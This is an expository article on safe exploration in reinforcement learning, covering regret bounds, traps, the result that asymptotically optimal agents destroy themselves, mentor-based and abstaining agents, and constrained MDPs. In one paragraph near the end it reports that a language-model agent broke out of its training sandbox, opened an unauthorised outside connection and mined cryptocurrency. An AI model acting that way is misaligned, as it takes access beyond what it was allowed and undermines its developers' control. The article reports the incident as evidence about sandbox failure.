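# Restricting exploration with cost constraints in reinforcement learning

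## How a reinforcement learning agent explores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent isn't shown the right action. After each action, it receives a number that measures how good the immediate result was, and it adjusts its behavior. To learn this way it has to explore, which means taking some actions to learn about the environment rather than because they look best on present knowledge. The agent cannot yet predict the results of some of these actions, and in a physical setting some can damage or destroy it. One family of methods restricts exploration by giving the agent a second number, a cost, and a limit on how much cost it may accumulate.

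### Rewards, policies and regret

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

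A rover on a grid three squares high and five wide carries samples from a lander in the bottom left corner to a depot in the bottom right. The example ignores the return trip. The squares are the states, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. The move that reaches the depot earns a reward of 10, and every other move earns 0. The two lower squares of the middle column are dark, and the rest of the grid is bare rock, where every move succeeds. Nobody knows whether the dark ground is a firm crust, as good as rock, or sand so soft that the rover would sink and no action could ever move it again. In MDP terms, the rewards are known but some of the transition probabilities are not. The depot is four moves away straight across the dark ground and eight by the detour along the top row.

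A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. In the standard definition, which Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, also use, the expected total reward of a policy is

V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything left to chance. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78 per delivery. The direct route, if the ground is firm, is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

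Regret is the usual measure of how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the reward the agent would have earned by following the best policy, had it known the true environment from the start, minus the reward it did earn. If the dark ground is firm, a rover that always takes the detour builds up a regret of 2.51 per delivery, or 251 after a hundred deliveries. If the ground is soft, the detour is the best policy and the rover's regret is zero. A rover that sinks on its first trip adds a regret of 4.78 for that delivery and for every later one it misses. Regret therefore counts the undelivered samples but not the loss of the rover itself.

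### Why some exploration is necessary

The simplest rule for choosing actions involves no exploration. The agent always takes the action with the best record so far, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the greedy approach. Suppose the rover happens to make its first delivery by the detour. Its estimate for the detour is now 4.78, while its estimate for the untried route is still at its starting value, say zero, so a greedy rover will keep taking the detour forever.

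An agent can miss the best action even after trying it, if the first few rewards happen to be low. In a standard test on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards, a greedy rule found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, the first few tries of the best action had turned out badly and the rule never went back to it. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible. *ReversedQ* (2026) describes this as premature convergence to suboptimal policies, and treats the balance between exploring and exploiting what the agent already knows as the central problem of learning online (while acting).

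### Four ways to explore

The crudest remedy is to make some choices at random. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the greedy action, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) classes this as undirected exploration and notes that its guarantees are weak, typically convergence to the best behaviour in the limit. The agent also makes its random choices without regard to danger. Every detour passes through the top square of the middle column, which has dark ground directly to its south. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the rover turns south there with probability 0.025 on each pass. Over a hundred deliveries, it has at least a 92 per cent chance of driving onto the dark ground at least once, even if the ground looks unpromising.

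Other methods steer the agent towards what it does not know. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced R-MAX, which starts from a deliberately optimistic model. In this model, every action that the agent has not tried often enough earns the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where that reward continues. The agent computes the best policy for the model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state enough times (the required number grows with the cube of the number of states), it replaces the optimistic assumptions about that action with the frequencies it has observed. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such a policy always either earns close to the best reward or leads quickly to new knowledge, and that the agent reaches near-optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. One can also see the method as adding a reward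 bonus for rarely tried actions. The rover heads for the dark ground on its first trip because the imagined reward is highest there.

R-MAX is an early and rather extreme case of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means planning as if each unknown quantity took its best plausible value. In milder versions, the optimism fades with experience. For a choice among a few actions, Murphy gives a rule that adds c/√N to each action's average reward, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c sets the size of the bonus. Four times as many tries halve the bonus. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to whole MDPs with an algorithm called UCRL2. It builds the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data so far, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows a near-optimal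 policy for it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The rover would therefore drive across the dark squares as long as one plausible MDP has firm ground under them.

Posterior sampling replaces optimism with a random draw from the agent's belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. At the start of each episode (here, each delivery), the agent draws one MDP from the belief, solves it, follows the resulting policy to the end of the episode and updates the belief with what it saw. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes this as selecting policies according to the probability that they are optimal. The idea goes back to 1933, and it takes less computation than many optimistic methods because the agent solves only one MDP at a time.

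Posterior sampling is more cautious than optimism over a single delivery, but not over many. Suppose the rover believes there is only a one in ten chance that the crust is firm. An optimistic rover crosses at once, whereas one using posterior sampling has a one in ten chance of crossing on each delivery. Taking the detour gives it no information about the dark ground, so its belief and its chance of crossing stay the same. Within a hundred deliveries it will almost certainly have crossed, and nine times out of ten it will have sunk.

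### Ergodic environments and traps

These methods can lead to such behaviour because their proofs, though sound, assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. In such an environment the agent can recover from every mistake, though it loses some time. A trap is a state, or set of states, from which the agent cannot reach the rest of the environment. If the dark ground is soft, each dark square is a trap.

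(Usage varies. Jaksch and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for the stricter condition that *every* policy sooner or later reaches every state, and use "communicating" for what Moldovan and Abbeel call ergodic. For questions of safety the looser sense is the useful one, since what matters is whether a way back exists.)

Both ε-greedy and posterior sampling assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. For ε-greedy to converge in the limit, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, which a stuck rover cannot do. Posterior sampling, in its usual form, works in episodes that start afresh however the last one ended, which is reasonable for a simulator that can be reset but not for a rover on Mars.

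In the regret bound for UCRL2, the assumption appears as a number, the diameter D of the MDP. For each pair of states, Jaksch and colleagues take the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other, and D is the largest of these averages. They show that with S states, A actions and T steps, the regret of UCRL2 is with high probability at most of order D·S·√(A·T), leaving out logarithmic factors. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the regret per step shrinks towards zero. On firm ground the rover's grid has a diameter of 6, the number of moves between opposite corners. On soft ground no policy leads out of the dark squares, so D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge this and remark that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound of this kind.

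Brafman and Tennenholtz use a subtler standard, scoring a policy by the state from which it does worst. They do so because a learner without prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is good until it has tried the alternatives, so it can only learn to behave well in states that it can visit many times. This is a fair account of what learning can achieve. But if the grid contains a trap, the worst state is the bottom of the sand, where every policy earns nothing. Every policy then gets the same score, so a rover that sinks still meets the standard. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that their results are mainly of interest where every state stays reachable.

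How much this matters depends on how many real environments are ergodic, and Moldovan and Abbeel think few interesting ones are. They complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, when most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) say it is well known that agents designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps where traps exist. They also prove that, under certain conditions, thorough exploration ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity.

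### Planning that counts the value of information

One approach does not need mistakes to be reversible. The Bayes-optimal agent treats its own belief b as part of the state, and plans over what it might learn as well as over where it might go. Its value function, in Murphy's presentation, satisfies

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P averages the transition probabilities over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen where it ended up. An experiment is worth making when the better decisions it allows later outweigh its expected price now. No bonus is necessary.

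Whether the rover should explore depends heavily on whether it can recover from a failure. Suppose a hundred equally valuable deliveries remain, and let p be the probability that the dark ground is firm. If soft sand would spoil only one delivery and the rover could then return to the detour, one attempt is worth making whenever p exceeds about 2 per cent. If soft sand would disable the rover permanently, p has to exceed 66 per cent. A Bayes-optimal agent can also decide to stop exploring for good. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives nothing until some unknown moment, possibly never, and always gives 1 after that. The agent tries the second action early on, but if a try at step 100 still gives nothing, no later try is worth the lost reward.

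Bayes-optimal exploration has two problems. First, it is usually impractical to compute exactly. Even in the simple problem of choosing repeatedly among n actions that either give a reward or do not, the number of possible beliefs after h steps is of order h²ⁿ, which is about 10⁴⁰ for ten actions and a hundred steps, so practical methods approximate. Second, the agent maximises average reward even when that means risking its own loss. At p = 0.7, the Bayes-optimal rover drives onto the dark ground and accepts a 30 per cent chance of being lost for good, because doing so raises the average reward per delivery from 4.78 to 5.10. Many operators would refuse that gamble, but the current reward function does not include that preference.

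### The case for restricting exploration

In *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2017) write that exploration should be restricted because, in many practical situations, "too much exploration can severely impact an RL agent". They say the natural way to express these restrictions is as constraints on cost functions, which measure the harm that particular behaviours do. Their example is a Mars rover that has to reach its target quickly while avoiding ditches it might never get out of.

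Kim and colleagues made much the same argument five years earlier. Their example was a robot that may suffer heavy damage in unfamiliar terrain or stray so far from its charging station that it needs a costly rescue. In a milder example, a route-recommendation system that learns travel times by sending cars down different roads should take account of the tolls. Both papers model the environment as a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget.

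The claim has an empirical part and a practical part, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. Exploration does severe harm in some environments, but in a simulator or an ergodic world it may only waste time. Cost functions are a good way to prevent severe harm only if someone can write a suitable one before the agent has explored. Lee and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards and costs from the outset and lacks only the transition probabilities. For the rover on the grid, this means an engineer has to assign costs to the dark squares before anything has driven on them.

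## Why unrestricted exploration can destroy an agent

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A small risk becomes a large one if an agent takes it often enough. Suppose each try of an unfamiliar action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, independently of the other tries. The chance of surviving n tries is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.7 per cent after 500. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 500, the risk per try could be at most about 1 in 50,000.

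The 37 per cent figure assumes that the risks are independent, as when the rover crosses a hundred different patches of ground, or when chance renews the hazard each time, such as a gust of wind hitting a helicopter. If the 1 per cent is instead doubt about a single patch, the first crossing shows whether that patch is safe, and a rover that survives can cross it another 499 times without danger. Exploration is usually more like crossing different patches, because an agent explores by going to places it has not yet tried.

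Exploring more and more cautiously does not necessarily save an agent. If the risk of destruction on the nth try is 1/(n + 1), the chance of surviving N tries is 1/(N + 1), which is about 1 per cent after 100 tries and keeps falling towards zero. If the risk is 1/(n + 1)², the chance of survival never drops below one half. In general, an agent has some chance of surviving forever only if its risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

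### Why optimism leads towards danger

Optimism and exploration bonuses add to the problem because they steer the agent towards the actions it knows least about. The R-MAX bonus, as Moldovan and Abbeel present it, depends on how little the agent knows, regardless of the danger, so an unexplored patch of gravel and an unexplored cliff edge earn the same bonus. Once the rover has learned about the gravel, the bonus there disappears, and the rover favours the cliff edge, where the bonus remains.

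Optimism about uncertain rewards can also destroy an agent. Suppose one action reliably brings a reward of 5, while another could plausibly bring anything from −100 to 6. An optimistic agent picks the second because it might bring 6. This is reasonable if the agent faces the same choice thousands of times, since trying the second action once loses at most 105 relative to the first, and the agent can then switch back. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that optimism relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes, and that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely later.

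Liaw and Plaut prove a version of this. Their agent receives a series of inputs, and for each one it either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or commits, which means running a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well on familiar inputs, and its reward may fall in proportion to an input's distance from them. If extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, then for some reward functions an algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once behave this way. Real losses are finite, so the infinite regret is an idealisation, but an agent can still lose more in one careless try than it could earn back in its working life.

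### Why regret guarantees fail

UCRL2's regret bound gives no useful guarantee when the environment contains a trap, and a cleverer algorithm would not fix this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to a state that gives a high reward, say 1, on every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0. The agent cannot leave either state and has no information about which action is which, so it can only guess. Over T steps, a wrong guess loses T − 1 in reward, so the expected regret is (T − 1)/2, which stays close to one half per step however long the agent runs.

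*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) contains another simple example in which no policy learns successfully. Learning becomes feasible if some policy can keep revisiting every state, which is the ergodicity assumption again. Without this assumption, a guarantee needs either an extra source of information or a lower standard of success.

Regret compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start, so it counts all the reward lost by falling into a trap. A more lenient standard compares the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that meet this standard and found that even they explore enough to destroy themselves.

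### An agent that has to try everything

The setting is more general than an MDP. The environment can be anything a computer program could simulate, including one whose rules change over time, and it never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward given the history so far, rescaled so that a value of 1 means maximal reward on every step from now on.

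An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best possible value and the agent's value tends to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over all steps so far tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions, one that gives a reward two times in three and another that gives it one time in three. The strong standard requires the probability that the agent picks the better action to approach 1, while the weak standard requires this only of the share of steps on which it does so. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep making bad choices as long as they become rare.

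Both standards measure the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy available from its present position. A rover stuck in soft sand earns nothing, but no other policy could earn anything from there either, so the rover counts as behaving optimally. Plaut and colleagues reject such standards for high-stakes uses because an agent that enters Hell counts as a success. But this leniency is an advantage for a negative result, because any danger that comes with such a weak guarantee will be hard to avoid by requiring a stronger one.

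The main theorem's only condition on the true environment is the No Heaven assumption that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the future that it cares about. The assumption excludes environments in which the agent could secure near-maximum reward permanently and sensibly stop looking for anything better. It is not very restrictive, and Cohen and colleagues add that their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it.

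They derive a "try everything" lemma from this. If a situation keeps recurring and a computer could recognise it, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out from that situation every plan that a computer could work out, and will do so infinitely often for each plan.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent carries out the plan n times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent completes the plan for the (n + 1)th time, and that pays the maximum reward forever after. A program could simulate this imaginary environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. Since the agent never makes the extra try, it sees exactly the same things in both environments and behaves in the same way. In the imaginary one, it therefore keeps passing up chances to reach a value of 1, while its own value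 stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent has to try the plan at least once more, and the same argument applies however many times it has already tried. (For plans of several steps, the proof proceeds by induction on their length.)

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and would have to do so again if it survived.

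Theorem 1 follows from the lemma. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some plan of fixed length would cause it with at least some fixed probability ε, starting from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. Each time, the probability that the event has still not happened is multiplied by at most 1 − ε, so it tends to zero. Therefore, for any given event, with probability 1 either it happens or it becomes inaccessible. Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which the situation has to recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

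Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the agent's "destruction" undefined, because any simple definition, such as zero reward forever, would have awkward exceptions, and the theorem holds whichever definition is used. They call an agent *incapacitated* if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They think it is fair for an advanced agent in the real world, because ordinary abilities bring the power of self-destruction. They note that staff in mental hospitals know even a pen gives people that power.

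The term "incapacitated" is still somewhat loaded. If an engineer fences off every patch of soft sand, the rover can no longer sink, so it meets this definition even though it can still make deliveries. The theorem also gives no probabilities for the two outcomes. It does establish that an agent with this guarantee cannot remain both intact and exposed to danger forever, so any lasting safety has to come from the environment and not from the agent's own restraint.

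### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent can show such restraint, as the calculation for Cohen and colleagues' two-action example shows. The first action always gives a reward of ½, and the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to the second action never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i, which is ¼ for step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

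If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. If it tries the second action once, at step 0, it has a ¼ chance of finding a reward of 1 that lasts forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and then goes back to the safe action. The value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Exploration is therefore worthwhile at the start. Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing. That rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Even if one makes the generous assumption that any later starting time would give the agent a value of 1, the value of another try is at most

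(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 available from the safe action. Waiting before the next try does not improve the odds, because the agent learns nothing in the meantime. By the same bound, a failed try at step 9 would already have been reason enough to stop for good.

The agent is right to stop exploring given what it knows, but it could still be wrong. If the second action starts giving reward at step 101, the agent will never find out and will earn half the possible reward forever. Because it can stop exploring, a Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal, but it can also avoid the outcome that Theorem 1 describes.

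Bayes-optimal agents are not guaranteed to strike the right balance between learning and safety. When a reader suggested using them in an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial belief, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some initial belief. For example, an agent that starts out confident that dark ground is firm will drive straight onto it. Cohen still thinks Bayesian planning balances learning and safety better than asymptotic optimality does.

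### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor might be a human, or an existing program that is safe but not especially good at the task. When Mentee chooses its own actions, it takes whichever appears best given its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to the mentor and watches.

The difficult part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee keeps a belief about the mentor's policy as well as one about the environment, and calculates how much both would be likely to change if the mentor took over for the next m steps. This quantity is the expected information gain. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

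β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)},

where G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η sets how readily it explores. The weights add up to 1, so β can never exceed 1. Including recent values of G keeps the probability up for the whole length of a burst of mentoring, which matters when something is only learnable over several consecutive steps.

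Two theorems show that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero and that its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both assume that Mentee's effective planning horizon stays bounded and that its initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The probability of deferring tends to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and deferring at a fixed rate forever would require it to gain an infinite amount of information. Once Mentee can predict the results of following the mentor, it chooses a policy that it expects to do at least as well.

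To test this, Cohen and colleagues placed Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square also had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. A rover entering ten such unknown squares would have an 11 per cent chance of missing every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with three asymptotically optimal agents. One used posterior sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts when they expect to learn a lot. All the agents began with the same belief about the squares and used the same approximate planner, which looked six steps ahead.

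Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its own mentor and the three other agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on a fraction 0.067 ± 0.025 of its steps, about one in fifteen. Its weaknesses mostly involved speed, since its probability of deferring fell slowly and it took time to return to a dispenser after the mentor had moved it away.

The experiment supports the theory in a small case, but the conditions favoured Mentee. The mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps, which a human supervisor of a real robot would lack. The comparison also left out a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor. Because the penalty for each step in a trap was forty times a dispenser's average reward, such an agent would probably not have entered unknown squares at all. It would have collected little reward, but including it would have shown how much of Mentee's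 advantage came from the mentor's help and how much from caution alone.

Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. When it acts for itself, it can still fall into a trap if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues say that they don't guarantee the agent's overall safety.

### How much the theorem proves

The proof uses strange imaginary environments in which the laws of nature change as soon as the agent has jumped off a cliff for the seventh time. An agent that is allowed to ignore such possibilities does not need to try everything, and engineers do not normally ask for a guarantee that covers them. Another reader made this point in the discussion with Cohen, arguing that people can do well without exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Cohen answered that people are only fairly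 sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty present the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This seems right for the rover, whose uncertainty about the dark ground is ordinary. But the answer also implies that the theorem by itself applies only to agents with an extremely broad guarantee, and that the case for more ordinary agents rests on examples like the rover and the Heaven or Hell problem.

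The theorem also concerns an infinite future and gives no rate at which destruction becomes likely. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with a 1 per cent risk of destroying it. In a million steps it takes 20 such actions and has an 82 per cent chance of surviving. If its working life ends there, its certain destruction in the limit matters little in practice. The gridworld agents fell into traps much sooner, but their environment contained many traps.

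A more practical objection is that most reinforcement learning happens in simulators. A simulated crash wastes some computing time, but the environment then resets, and the theorem does not apply to environments that reset. Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents similarly try to keep a small child's surroundings nearly ergodic: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not."

Plaut and colleagues accept that one could train agents entirely in controlled settings, but reply that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations in the real world, where models often behave unpredictably. That is a good reason to worry about deployment, but only partly an argument about exploration. If the agent stops learning when it leaves the simulator, any harm it then does comes from a mistake in generalising. But it may have to keep learning, because conditions change or because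 the simulator was inaccurate. Nobody can accurately simulate the dark ground, for example, without knowing what it is made of. An agent that has to keep learning also has to explore in an environment that does not reset.

The sandbox that contains an agent during training can also fail. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a language-model agent called ROME, describes how the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. The developers attribute this to the optimisation process in general and do not mention exploration, so the incident is stronger evidence that a training sandbox can fail than that exploration is dangerous.

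### Asking for help, or doing nothing

Human supervision can also help an agent avoid mistakes, provided the agent knows when to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues worked out how an agent could decide when to ask without a simulator, resets or any initial knowledge of the environment. On each step, the agent may ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. The agent assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that if the mentor's action is safe in one state, it is probably safe in a similar state, and the difference in risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

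The algorithm first picks the action it would take if there were no danger. It then finds the nearest state in which it asked for help as a precaution and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random, so that it keeps learning the mentor's policy in familiar states.

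Plaut and colleagues measure safety by the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the task, which is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, where μₜ is the chance of avoiding it at step t. A falling average risk per step does not guarantee that this product stays high, as the 1/(n + 1) example shows. They therefore require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps T grows. The algorithm achieves this by setting a stricter standard of similarity for longer tasks. They prove that an agent that is safe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even in an environment with traps and infinitely many states.

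Both the regret and the number of requests for help grow roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of quantities that describe a state. Since the power is less than 1, the agent asks for help on a shrinking proportion of its steps, but the proportion shrinks much more slowly when n is large. Leaving out constants, over a million steps the agent would ask on about 3 per cent of them if one number described the state and on about 53 per cent if ten did, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Another obstacle they name is that the agent has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, which amounts to solving the open problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The regret is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor could meet the guarantee and still suffer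 serious harm.

Liaw and Plaut point out that there may also not be enough mentors for a growing number of AI systems. They let the agent abstain instead. The agent draws a trusted region around the inputs on which its policy is known to work. It commits only inside that region, and only where the evidence so far does not show that committing does harm. The region is larger for longer tasks, over which the agent can tolerate larger mistakes. If the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, the regret per step tends to zero.

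They also prove that this caution has a limit. If every input is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot find out whether committing is beneficial without risking a huge loss, and no algorithm can guarantee that regret per step tends to zero. The agent can then do no better than abstain every time. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is for a parked rover but not for a helicopter in mid-air.

If an agent has neither a mentor nor a safe way of doing nothing, someone can still tell it in advance what to avoid. Most of the work that Plaut and colleagues place in this category uses constrained MDPs. In some of it, the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic. In some, it knows one entirely safe policy and is reset regularly. Either way, a person supplies information that the agent would otherwise have to gain by risking its own destruction.

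## Maximising reward within a cost budget

In a constrained MDP, or CMDP, this information takes the form of a cost function C(s, a), the cost of taking action a in state s, and a cost budget ĉ. A policy π has an expected total cost, discounted in the same way as its expected total reward V(π):

C(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The agent looks for the policy with the highest V(π) among those with C(π) ≤ ĉ. Kim and colleagues point out that a designer can use several cost functions, each with its own budget, for harms that cannot be measured on one scale. The budget could also limit the cost of every run, or of all but a small share of runs. Kim and colleagues limit the average cost mainly because that problem is computationally easier to solve.

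The model comes from engineering, where a controller might have to keep delays short while limiting losses. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) lists applications from highway management in 1982 to smart grids, finance and robotics. Eitan Altman developed much of the theory, and Lee and colleagues cite his 1999 book for both the model and the method of solving it.

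Suppose the rover has found firm ground and repeats the same job forever, so the model needs only one state. On each step it can drive fast, which earns a reward of 10 and causes 1 unit of wear, or drive slowly, which earns 2 and causes no wear. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget for total discounted wear is 5. Always driving fast earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100 but causes 10 units of discounted wear, twice the budget. Always driving slowly earns 20 and causes no wear.

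### A linear program over visits

The standard method of solution does not search through policies directly. It works with the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are both simple weighted sums of these numbers, so the best ones solve a linear program:

maximise Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), subject to

- flow: Σₐ x(s′, a) = b₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a), for every state s′
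- budget: Σ C(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ ĉ
- sign: x(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action.

Here b₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and sums without a subscript run over all states and actions. The flow condition makes the counts consistent with the environment. The agent can only be in s′ if it started or arrived there, so the visits to s′ must equal the starting probability plus the discounted arrivals. The budget condition caps the total cost, and the sign condition rules out negative counts.

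In the example, every action leads back to the same state, so the flow condition is x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 + 0.9 × [x(fast) + x(slow)], and the two counts add up to 10. The budget condition is x(fast) ≤ 5. Moving one visit from slow to fast adds 8 to the reward, so the best solution makes x(fast) as large as the budget allows. This gives x(fast) = x(slow) = 5 and a reward of 5 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 60.

To turn the solution into a policy, one divides each count by the total for its state:

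π(s, a) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

The rover therefore drives fast with probability ½ on every step. (In a state that the agent never visits, the formula gives 0/0, and any choice will do.) Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why policies that depend only on the present state can do as well as any other. Applying the formula to the counts of any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, gives a policy of this kind with the same counts, and hence the same reward and cost. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the linear program to countably many states and actions.

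### Why the best policy is usually random

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. In the linear program, the possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat faces, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear program always has a solution at a corner. The budget cuts through this shape and creates new corners partway between the old ones. In the example, the shape is a line from "always slow" to "always fast", and the budget cuts it in the middle.

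Szepesvári, citing Altman's book, notes that with n cost budgets there is always a best policy that randomises between actions in at most n states. A rover with a thousand states and one budget therefore needs to randomise in at most one of them.

Even so, the coin toss can increase the reward a great deal. If the rover has to take the same action every time, the only policy within budget is "always slow", which earns 20 instead of 60. Szepesvári observes that random choices are hard to justify to customers, or in a self-driving car, where people will ask who is accountable for them. But requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem harder to compute. Even checking whether one exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem.

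A rover can avoid the coin toss if it remembers its discounted wear so far and drives fast whenever the unspent budget covers the next fast step. It drives fast for six steps, which uses 4.69 units, and then slowly for five, until discounting has reduced the cost of a fast step to the 0.31 units that remain. Continuing like this, it spends the whole budget and earns 60. In this example, each unit of wear adds 8 to the reward from driving slowly, so every policy earns 20 plus 8 times its cost, regardless of when it drives fast.

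### Dependence on the starting state

The best policy in a CMDP usually depends on where the agent is likely to start, because the budget limits the average cost over all starts. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state. Suppose half of all missions now begin in a sandy basin that the rover can't leave, where it can only drive slowly and suffers no wear. The other half begin on the firm ground as before. Driving fast on every firm step now has an average cost of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is within budget. The best policy on the firm ground is therefore to drive fast all the time instead of half the time, even though the ground itself is the same.

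This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most planning algorithms rely. Under the principle, the remainder of a best policy, from any state it reaches, is itself a best policy for the problem that starts there. A rover on the firm ground has an expected remaining cost of 10, so its policy is not even permissible for the problem that starts there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that the only optimal policy of a CMDP may violate the principle, and that the difficulty disappears if the limit applies to each actual run instead of the average. Limiting only the average is also a safety concern, because it allows more damage on hard missions when easy ones cause little.

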